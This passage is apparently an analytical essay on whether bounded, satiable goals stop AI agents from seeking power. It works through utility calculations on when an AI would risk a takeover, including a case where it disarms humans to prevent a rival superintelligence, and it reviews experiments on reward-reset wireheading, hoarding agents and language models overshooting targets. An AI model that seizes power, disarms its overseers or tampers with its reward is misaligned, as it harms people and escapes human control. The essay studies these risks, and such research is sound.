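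Counting is useful only while the agent can correct a mistake. If its goal is to have ten paperclips on a desk at noon on Friday, it has a reason to recount them that morning. By the afternoon, nothing it does can change whether it succeeded, so it would keep counting only if it valued its own confidence instead of the paperclips.

To see how much risk doubt can justify before the deadline, suppose success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. Each unit of resources pays for an independent check that removes about 63% of the remaining doubt, so after R units the chance of having failed is e⁻ᴿ. The attainable value is then

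V(R) = 1 − e⁻ᴿ.

This curve is concave and never becomes flat because of how checking works. Forethought's risk-averse AI has a similarly shaped curve, but its shape comes from training.

With 10 units, the agent is 99.995% sure of achieving its goal. Suppose it could try to seize another 10, but would lose everything, including its paperclips, if it failed. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds V(10)/V(20), so the agent would accept at most a 0.0045% risk of failure, or about 1 in 22,000. An agent whose utility was simply R would accept a risk of up to 50%.

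| How the agent's doubt falls | V(10) | V(20) | Highest acceptable risk to go from 10 units to 20 | Highest acceptable risk to go from 10 units to 10⁴⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As e⁻ᴿ | 0.99995 | 0.999999998 | 0.0045% | 0.0045% |
| As 1/R | 0.9 | 0.95 | About 5% | 10% |
| As e⁻ᴿ, but never below 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | None | None |
| No doubt, and utility equals R | 10 | 20 | 50% | Almost 100% |

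If the agent doesn't know how good its checks are, its doubt might fall as slowly as 1/R, because it can't rule out that they catch almost nothing. It would then accept a risk of about 5% to gain another 10 units. But it would accept a risk of only 10% even for the resources of a galaxy, because they could add at most the remaining 0.1 of utility.

Some doubts may be impossible to reduce, however many resources an agent uses. If an agent suspects that its senses are unreliable, a thousand recounts using the same senses won't help. Such a doubt lowers the agent's expected utility but gives it no reason to use more resources. In the table's example of doubt that never falls below 1 in 1,000, V(R) levels off at about 7 units. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superintelligence would always think of another way to check, but nobody knows whether that is true.

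An agent is cautious in these examples because it is already nearly sure of success. With only 1 unit, it would be 63% sure and would accept a risk of about 37% to get 20 units. Giving an agent enough resources to check its work properly can therefore make it less willing to gamble for more.

Bostrom allows an exception if the AI's goal also penalizes strategies with very wide effects on the world. A small penalty on resource use would have a similar effect. If each unit lowers the agent's utility by 0.001, it stops at about 6.9 units. If the penalty falls to a millionth, it stops at about 13.8, so a penalty a thousand times smaller only doubles how much it uses. The penalty has to apply to whatever the agent builds, as with the lazy agent that could build a servant.

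These limits on acceptable risk also assume that the agent loses its paperclips if an attempt fails. If the paperclips are safe in a drawer and the only penalty is being switched off, the agent loses nothing by trying, because the threat of shutdown deters an agent only if it still needs to do something. Even a tiny chance of greater certainty is then worth taking.

### Upkeep

Some goals are never finished because their results can be undone. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is for one particular car to be red. They think it could still spend extra energy making sure the car is red and building defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. An AI with the goal of protecting something until the end of time might prepare for aliens who could arrive millions of years from now.

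How much protection the car needs depends on how long it has to stay red. If there is a 1% risk each year that someone repaints it, it has a 99% chance of staying red for a year, a 37% chance for a century, a 0.004% chance for a thousand years and no chance of staying red forever. Cutting the risk to one in a million a year gives it a 37% chance of staying red for a million years, but still no chance of staying red forever. A fixed level of protection therefore cannot achieve an endless goal unless it eliminates the risk entirely.

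Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that protection which improves very slowly can be enough to give something a chance of surviving for ever. They consider something that survives as long as at least one copy does, and whose owner replaces any lost copy from a surviving one. If each copy has a 1% chance of perishing in any year, and the copies fail independently, two copies have a 1 in 10,000 chance of perishing in the same year. Any fixed number of copies will eventually all perish together. But the chance of surviving for ever is above zero if the number of copies grows with the logarithm of time, provided it grows fast enough for the level of risk.

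For instance, the owner could start with two copies and add another in year 10, year 100, year 1,000, and so on. The chance of ever losing all the copies would then be about 0.1%, and after a billion years there would be just 11 copies. If half the copies always survived or were lost together, 20 copies would be as safe as 11 independent ones. Sandberg and Armstrong conclude that greatly reducing a long-term risk doesn't necessarily take enormous resources.

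They also point out that copying has a limit, because some dangers affect every copy at once. Beyond a certain point, these shared dangers outweigh separate accidents so much that adding more copies doesn't help. If the shared danger never shrinks towards zero, nothing can last forever. The last such danger may be that matter becomes too unstable to store information.

Copies don't help if the AI cares about one particular car. Eubanks (2008), who also studied how to survive for ever, distinguishes "being many" from "being smart", and concludes that a singular thing has to rely on being smart. Copies would also protect less well against hostile aliens than against accidents, because an enemy able to destroy one copy could probably find the others. To be safe from an enemy, the AI might need as many resources as the strongest rival it could ever meet. Sandberg and Armstrong's result therefore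 weakens the argument from upkeep when the threat is independent accidents, but not when it is war.

How a goal counts time can matter even more than the kind of threat. Suppose using R units a year for defence lowers the yearly risk of losing the red paint to e⁻ᴿ. An agent that uses 10 units a year could try to seize enough to use 20, but would lose the car at once if it failed.

| What the agent values | Value at 10 units a year | Value at 20 units a year | Highest acceptable risk |
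|---|---|---|---|
| The car being red at the end of one year | 0.99995 | 0.999999998 | 0.0045% |
| Each year the car is red, with γ = 0.9 | 9.996 | 10.000 | 0.04% |
| Each year the car is red, with γ = 0.99 | 99.55 | 100.00 | 0.45% |
| Each year the car is red, all years counting equally | 22,026 | 485 million | 99.995% |

An agent that cares only about one year is extremely cautious. The defences work equally well for an agent that counts all years equally, but that agent is extremely reckless because doubling the yearly spending raises the expected life of the paint from about 22,000 years to 485 million, a gain worth almost any gamble.

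An agent might instead value only the car staying red forever, with no credit for a shorter time. Budgets of 10 and 20 units a year are then both worth 0 to it, because the paint will eventually be lost with either, so it has no reason to prefer the larger one. But it would risk everything for even a tiny chance of a budget that keeps growing, since it will otherwise certainly fail.

This makes upkeep a more serious problem than doubt for setpoint goals, since most of them need continual maintenance. A target of 20 degrees doesn't specify whether the room has to stay at 20 for a night or for a billion years. Designers can limit the problem by setting a deadline or discounting later years, though the closer the discount factor γ is to 1, the more the agent will risk.

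Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the AI caring about the very distant future. Carlsmith considers this a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk, which often rest on the assumption that an AI will care about the whole future of the universe. Companies will want AIs that can carry out plans lasting perhaps a year, and those AIs will have to care about what happens over that year, but Carlsmith sees no direct route from there to caring about all of time.

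### Mixed wants

One insatiable want is enough to make an agent insatiable, however many of its other wants are met. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have many complicated wants, and think that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely at least one of them is difficult or impossible to satisfy fully. For example, if an AI has a hundred unrelated wants and each has a 99% chance of being satiable, there is a 37% chance that all of them are.

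Such an AI won't necessarily risk trying to seize the universe. Suppose that satisfying one want is worth 0.99 to it, and that it also values 0.01 times the share of the universe it holds. If it has fully satisfied the want and holds a negligible share of the universe, its utility is about 0.99. Seizing the whole universe would raise this to 1. If a failed attempt would undo the satisfied want and leave the AI with a utility of 0, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99%.

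The AI holds back because it could lose what it already has, so the threshold falls if it has less to lose. If it would lose only 0.01 by failing, it would try whenever its chance of success was above 50%. If it would lose nothing, it would try with any chance of success.

The 99% figure also depends on a cap: an AI's share of the universe can't exceed 1, so the unsatisfied want can never add more than 0.01. Suppose the AI instead values each galaxy at 0.01, with no limit on how many it wants. A thousand galaxies would then add 10 to its utility, and it would try to seize them if its chance of success were above 9%. For a billion galaxies, a chance of about one in ten million would be enough. A weight of 0.01 therefore restrains the AI only if there is a limit on how much the second want can add.

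The Redwood Research proposal to satisfy AIs' wants when doing so takes few resources faces this problem. It compares this to feeding people, but people who fundamentally oppose a regime have more time and energy to organize a rebellion once they don't have to struggle for food. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* therefore includes the condition that an AI's remaining unintended wants must not come close to outweighing its fear of getting caught. Developers can meet this condition even if one of the AI's wants is insatiable, but they need to know roughly how much weight that want could add.

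Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with one satisfied want and one unsatisfied want still has more to gain overall. They treat this argument as a simplification of their deeper claim that restraint is an unstable structure for planning. By itself, the argument shows only that the AI would prefer to have more, not what it would risk to get it.

### What taking more would cost

Both sides of this dispute can accept that an agent with a finite target may never run out of uses for resources. They disagree about how much the agent would have to give up and risk to get more.

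Carlsmith recalls Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check that it has. He finds the example's silliness instructive. Since the task needs hardly any resources, the AI would attempt a takeover only if doing so had almost no downside. Carlsmith points out that the plan would be less appealing if it carried even a 1% chance of the AI being shut down and the paperclip being destroyed. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure it has made the paperclip, and a successful takeover would make it certain. If the takeover has a 99% chance of success, attempting it gives the AI a 99% chance of meeting its goal, compared with 99.9% for doing nothing, so the AI does nothing.

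A takeover can also be a bad choice even when success is guaranteed. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone wants to make one paperclip and to spend the next week with their family, but taking over the world would require a month away from home. If the paperclip and the week are each worth 1 to them, and they are 99.9% sure they have made the paperclip, staying at home is worth 1.999. A guaranteed takeover is worth only 1, because they would miss the week. Having several wants makes it more likely that one of them is insatiable, but it also gives the agent more to lose. Thorstad's example of not robbing a bank rests on the same point, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses against arguments that infer power-seeking from the usefulness of power.

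When people say they have no vast ambitions, Yudkowsky and Soares ask them to imagine a friendly genie that grants wishes exactly as intended and discloses every side effect. They then ask whether these people would really not consider wiping out malaria. The question is a good test of whether someone is satisfied, but the dispute is about effort and risk, which the genie removes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that greater ability makes the real world more like the example, because a smarter agent with more resources can change more with the same effort.

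Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's post, argues that taking power by force would be wasteful and risky even for very capable AIs, because wars use up resources and many others would fight back, including AIs with different goals. An AI that was defeated could lose everything. It could instead sell its labour and lawfully buy a "gargantuan number of paperclips". This argument is especially persuasive for modest targets, since an AI that wants ten paperclips can buy them with very little work.

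Erich Grunewald replied that humans faced similar drawbacks in fighting Neanderthals, who still died out, largely because of humans. Barnett accepted that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out when it competes with a more intelligent one, but denied that this happens by default. He was also much less worried about AIs that gained power peacefully. Owen Cotton-Barratt answered that these AIs might later decide, by legitimate means, that humans used too many resources, and leave only a small human population in something like a nature reserve.

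Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could do this kind of harm without being hostile. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered even though many people care about them, because humans also want land and wood. Humans had plenty of space elsewhere, but they could take the chimpanzees' habitat as well. Similarly, an AI might give up very little by leaving humans alone, but it would still give up something, so it would need a reason to leave them alone. Even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would start with Earth, because its resources are the nearest, and could make the planet uninhabitable.

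They add that humans could threaten an AI by building a rival superintelligence. This argument is stronger than the one from doubt because it makes inaction risky. In the earlier example, the AI's utility is 0.99 and it needs a 99% chance of success. If there is a 5% chance that humans will build a rival that takes everything from it, leaving humans alone is worth only 0.94, so the AI needs only a 94% chance of success if a successful takeover would remove this danger. Even an AI with no unsatisfied wants would then attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above 95%. A finite target can therefore remove an AI's reason to take more for its own use without removing its reason to disarm others.

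The two sides disagree less about AIs that could take over almost effortlessly. Carlsmith says the situation would be "extremely scary" if some AIs could do this in many different ways. Tarsney likewise finds that the general usefulness of power predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with such agents. Carlsmith thinks the incentives of weaker AIs also matter, because those AIs could help people improve cybersecurity and safety research before the most powerful ones arrive.

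A high threshold can be a safeguard with these weaker AIs, but only if they judge their chances accurately. According to *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, even a fairly weak AI might attempt a takeover because it overestimates its chances, and today's AIs already attempt problems too ambitious for them to complete reliably. An AI that requires a 99% chance of success will still try when its actual chance is 10% if it believes the chance is 99.5%.

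## What trained agents do with bounded rewards

The comparisons so far assume that an agent has the goal its designer wrote down, but modern AI systems get their goals from training. Developers score a neural network's behaviour with a reward function, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training doesn't copy the reward function into the network, so a bounded reward does not guarantee a bounded goal.

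Suppose developers train a heating system with a reward of minus the distance from 20 degrees, but only in houses where the heater is too weak to warm a room above 20. A network that tries to hold the room at 20 and one that tries to make it as hot as possible both leave the heater on all winter. They get the same reward, so training can't favour one over the other. In a house with a stronger heater, the first network stops at 20, while the second might heat the room to 30 and get a reward of −10. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls this goal misgeneralization, in which a system achieves the intended objective in conditions like its training but pursues a different one in use.

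A network may also fail to earn a high reward even in training. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the belief that a trained model satisfies its training objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" and argues that it is false. If so, a proof about the best policy for a bounded reward doesn't establish which policy training will produce.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer of Northeastern University tested whether capping the reward stops agents from exploiting it. Metoyer trained agents in MiniGrid, a collection of simple puzzles on a grid of tiles. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The reward falls from almost 1 for a quick solution to 0.1 for one on the last permitted step.

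The agent also has three needs: to explore, to grasp objects and to open doors. Each starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object removes the need to grasp, and opening a door removes the need to open one. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. The agent's reward at each step is the fall in the drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, so relieving its needs can never earn it more than 0.75 in total.

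Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that sets all three needs to zero and does nothing else. In DoorKey, only 2 of 80 training runs with this reset action learned to solve the puzzle, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, 0 of 20 runs learned to solve it with the reset action, compared with 20 of 20 without. A run counted as successful if the agent solved the puzzle in at least 90% of episodes towards the end of training.

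The table compares DoorKey runs with different rewards. Wherever the agent had needs, they grew by 1/160 at each step.

| What the agent got | Runs that solved DoorKey, out of 20 | Median resets per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task only | 11 | No reset |
| Task reward and needs | 20 | No reset |
| Task reward, needs and a free reset | 1 | 39 |
| The same, with a charge of 0.01 per reset | 3 | 27 |
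| The same, with a charge of 0.1 per reset | 20 | 0.4 |
| The same, with a charge of 1 per reset | 20 | 0 |

The needs helped when the agent could not reset them, probably because they rewarded it for picking up the key and unlocking the door. When it could reset them without penalty, it did worse than with no needs.

Metoyer calls the result wireheading, which means tampering with one's own source of reward. But these agents behaved almost at random, while the term suggests an agent that does little except press the reset button. They picked up the key in 73–92% of DoorKey episodes, opened the door in only 14–17%, and usually wandered until time ran out. An agent choosing among its seven actions at random would press reset on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6–10% of steps when their needs grew slowly, and on 19–27% when their needs grew faster. Metoyer also summarizes the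 result more cautiously, saying that the agents failed to learn the task and adjusted only how often they pressed reset.

### Why this was a failure of learning

An agent that doesn't solve the puzzle gets no task reward, so its whole return comes from relieving its needs and cannot exceed 0.75. Solving DoorKey usually takes about 17 steps, which earns a task reward of 0.976. Discounted with γ at 0.99, that is worth about 0.83, more than the 0.75 an agent can get without solving the puzzle. An agent that presses reset once and then solves the puzzle also gets the reward for relief, for a total of a little over 1.5.

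Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle and found that every layout had a solution that beat the ceiling. In DoorKey with the reset available, the best solution was worth at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained agents got about 0.7, collecting 93–96% of the maximum relief but missing the larger reward for finishing.

A ceiling on the needs does not by itself make solving the better choice. In extra DoorKey tests without a reset, Metoyer let the needs grow by 1/20 at each step, fast enough to build up even on a short walk to the goal. The shortest solution then fell to or below the ceiling on 35 of the 200 layouts. A solution in which the agent dropped the key and picked it up again along the way still exceeded the ceiling on all of them.

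These calculations assume that the agent can see the whole puzzle, but the real agents saw only a 7-by-7 patch. Metoyer did not work out the best policy for this limited view. However, agents with the same view and no reset solved the puzzle in 71 of 80 runs, and an agent with the reset could have behaved the same way by never pressing it.

Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that acting at random already satisfies the needs almost completely. A random agent presses reset about once every seven steps. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, it reaches only about 0.04 between presses, and the drive reaches about 0.006. Without learning anything, the agent therefore gets nearly all the relief available. It rarely reaches the goal by chance, so the reward for reaching it may be lost among the frequent small rewards for pressing.

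The logs fit this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey runs with a reset reached the goal at least once, typically after about 27,000 of the two million training steps. Of the 77 that later failed, only 7 had begun to learn how to reach it reliably. Most of these agents had never acquired the skill, so they didn't abandon it for the reset.

### What the ceiling limited

Metoyer also trained agents with an uncapped bonus, which added a fixed reward every time the agent did something such as picking up the key. The agents in all 20 runs learned to exploit it, with about 297 pick-ups per episode and a bonus return of about 77.

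The objective caused this failure. If the agent earned its total reward of 77 evenly over 640 steps, it got about 0.12 a step, which has a discounted value of about 12 at γ = 0.99, while solving the puzzle gave at most 1. Even a perfect learner would have kept picking up the key under this objective, but with the bounded reward it would have pressed reset once or twice and solved the puzzle.

The ceiling limited how much reward the agents could get from the reset, but not how often they pressed it. In one setup they pressed it about 173 times per episode, for relief worth less than 0.75 in total. The ceiling also didn't ensure that the agents learned the task, which a designer would care about most.

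The ceiling did mean that a small penalty could fix the problem. Pressing the reset again soon after the last press reduces drive by only about 0.006, so a penalty of 0.1 per press far outweighs the gain. Even the first press is worth little to an agent that goes on to solve the puzzle, because picking up the key and opening the door would relieve two of the needs anyway. Metoyer calculated that, in a smaller version of the puzzle, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. The unbounded bonus, by contrast, doesn't shrink with repetition. If pick-ups earned nearly all of the 77, each was worth about 0.26, so an agent penalized 0.1 for each would still gain about 0.16.

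Some agents without a reset also learned a habit that their reward did not favour. In DoorKey, they repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, which relieved the need to grasp while the other two needs rose almost to their maximum. No run did this when needs grew by 1/160 at each step, but 18 of 20 did when they grew by 1/30. In runs with even faster growth, these agents had returns from their needs of −1.54 to −1.27 per episode. This was better than doing nothing, which would have returned 0.75 − 3 = −2.25 because all three needs would have reached 1. Finishing would have been much better, but the agents never learned to do it.

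The habit depended on a rescaling step in PPO, the training algorithm Metoyer used. PPO estimates how much better each action turned out than expected, and many versions rescale these estimates within each batch of experience. Without the rescaling, none of the agents whose rewards came from relieving needs kept picking up the key. In KeyCorridor, some did so early in training, but almost all of them stopped. The reward function was the same with and without the rescaling, so a designer could not have used it to predict this difference.

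*Satisfied, Not Solving* is a single-author preprint, and its evidence comes from two small puzzles and one training algorithm, PPO. Apart from the rescaling and one change to the discount factor, Metoyer kept the same training settings throughout. Other settings might have worked better, particularly for how strongly PPO encourages random exploration. The program that detected events missed door openings during the first episode in each of the 16 parallel copies of the puzzle.

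Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments and reported all the results. Of 23 hypotheses, 9 were not supported. One was that a penalty of 0.1 per reset would be too small to restore the task, but it was enough in all 20 runs. Resets without a penalty stopped agents from learning in both puzzles, and the failed predictions don't weaken that finding. But they suggest that nobody can yet reliably predict when a bounded reward will produce this kind of failure.

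### Agents that hold their targets

Other agents have learned to regulate themselves from rewards of this kind. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports that an agent whose reward depended on its internal state learned to do so. According to the paper, earlier work by Naoto Yoshida and others found that simply rewarding an agent for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. This is expected, because such a reward makes the hundredth meal as valuable as the first. Yoshida and colleagues also describe simulations in which agents learned whole-body movement as a by-product of regulation, because they had to travel to reach food.

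An agent that regulates itself well may still take everything within reach. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Kingson Man trained pairs of agents in a simple world modelled on an experiment with capuchin monkeys. Only one agent, the possessor, has access to food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. Each agent's energy is high or low, and an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step unless it is fed. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

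The possessor's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and about 3 when it is low. Even at high energy, it gains by eating, because eating removes the 10% risk of a drop. Passing the food would raise its expected drive by about 0.29. Yoshida and Man conclude that an agent whose drive depends only on its own energy should always eat, and in 20 training runs such agents rarely passed any food. Because its energy needs constant upkeep, the possessor benefits from every meal even though its target is modest.

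The risk of the episode ending doesn't give the possessor a reason to share either. When its energy is high, its drive is only 0.05, so the ceiling on its future return is also 0.05 before any reward scaling. It therefore loses almost nothing if the partner starves and the episode ends. The same property might make an agent with satisfied needs unlikely to resist being switched off, but here it leaves the agent indifferent to its partner's survival.

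Seeing its partner's energy did not make the possessor share. Yoshida and Man got it to share only by adding half of the partner's drive to its own. With this reward, feeding a partner with low energy lowers the combined drive by about 1.5, which far outweighs the 0.29 the possessor risks by not eating. Possessors trained this way passed food often and kept both agents' energy high. Those that could also see the partner's energy learned to pass food mainly when the partner needed it. The same pattern held in two other worlds where the agents could move around. In all three worlds, agents with bounded goals could hoard or share, depending on whether their goals included the partner.

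### Language models with targets

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced eight small grid worlds that test whether agents can hold targets, balance several objectives and share resources. The tests are meant to catch failures such as maximizing a quantity that has a target or depleting a shared supply. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) put some of the same ideas into text to test language models without requiring them to navigate a map.

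Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did every task ten times, with 100 steps per run. In the simplest homeostasis task, the model reads the current level of something in its simulated body and chooses how many potatoes to eat. Random changes also push the level up or down. After each choice, the model reads a reward that is highest near the target level and falls as the level moves away in either direction. The rewards appeared only as text and did not update the model's weights, so the experiments tested how well models follow a bounded reward, not what they would learn from training on one.

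Both models largely succeeded with a single target. With two targets, they often started well and later consumed far too much of one resource. The table shows some of GPT-4o mini's choices in the most extreme example.

| Step | Units consumed for A and B | A's distance from its target afterwards | B's distance from its target afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 5 and 0 | 1 above | 287 above |
| 31 | 0 and 15 | 6 above | 309 above |
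| 32 | 0 and 20 | 10 above | 327 above |
| 33 | 0 and 25 | 7 above | 354 above |
| 99 | 0 and 325 | 6 below | 10,984 above |
| 100 | 6 and 0 | 3 above | 10,978 above |

The model could not consume a negative amount, so once B was far above its target, the best choice was to consume none and wait. Instead, the model consumed more at almost every step.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose infer that language models look bounded but have underlying mechanisms biased towards maximizing one thing without limit. The logs are weaker evidence for this inference than for the failure itself. Supplies were unlimited and the model could choose any whole number, so a model maximizing B could have chosen a billion units at once. GPT-4o mini chose 15, then 20, then 25, which looks more like continuing a number sequence. It also still responded to A, consuming exactly 6 units of it at step 100, when A was 6 units below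 its target. In two other runs, it kept choosing about 3 to 5 units of B long after passing the target.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer a similar explanation. A language model predicts the next piece of text from what came before, so it may copy the pattern of its recent answers even when the situation has changed. They also suggest that models may pick up a habit of maximizing from reinforcement learning, or that training may add up scores for different objectives instead of giving each one diminishing returns. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

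The models also had trouble with open-ended goals. In another task, they divided ten units at each step between two objectives, and each additional unit given to an objective earned less than the one before. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku moved from an even split to giving all ten units to the first objective until the end, when the totals were 1,076 and 154. If each objective's score were the logarithm of its total, the last ten units would have earned nearly seven times as much had they gone to the second objective. The model was therefore not maximizing its reward in this task either.

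Adding a sentence recommending balance to the prompt improved the results notably, but some runs still failed. In one, GPT-4o mini started with 5 units for each objective, then chose 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, and so on until it reached 0 and 10. It never moved back toward an even split in the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, and the first objective's total was still 125 at the end.

The homeostasis prompts included the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards", which restates a target as maximization. Repeating the test with a plain instruction to keep each level near its target would be useful. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt for a single target included the same phrase and the models mostly did well.

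Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta argue in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, that individual logs are more informative than averages because failures start at different steps and affect different objectives, so averaging can hide them. That is a good reason to publish the logs, but it doesn't explain why neither the paper nor the post reports how many of the ten runs failed on each task. Without those counts, readers can't tell whether the extreme example above was typical. Both models are also small and date from 2024, so the results may not apply to the much more capable systems released since.

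Long tasks can derail language models even when no target is involved. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson's test in which models run a simulated vending machine business. Every model had some runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in a loop, and these failures had no clear link to the conversation running out of space. Pihlakas and colleagues reply that the failures in their own tests follow particular patterns rather than reflecting general confusion. But to show that bounded goals are especially hard for these models, they would need to compare them with open-ended goals on tasks of similar length and difficulty.

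They also cite experiments by Seungpil Lee and colleagues in which language models played slot machines. The models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bet sizes. Because the models were given both freedoms together, the experiments don't isolate the effect of the targets. The targets may still have mattered, because an agent short of a finite target can have a reason to gamble.
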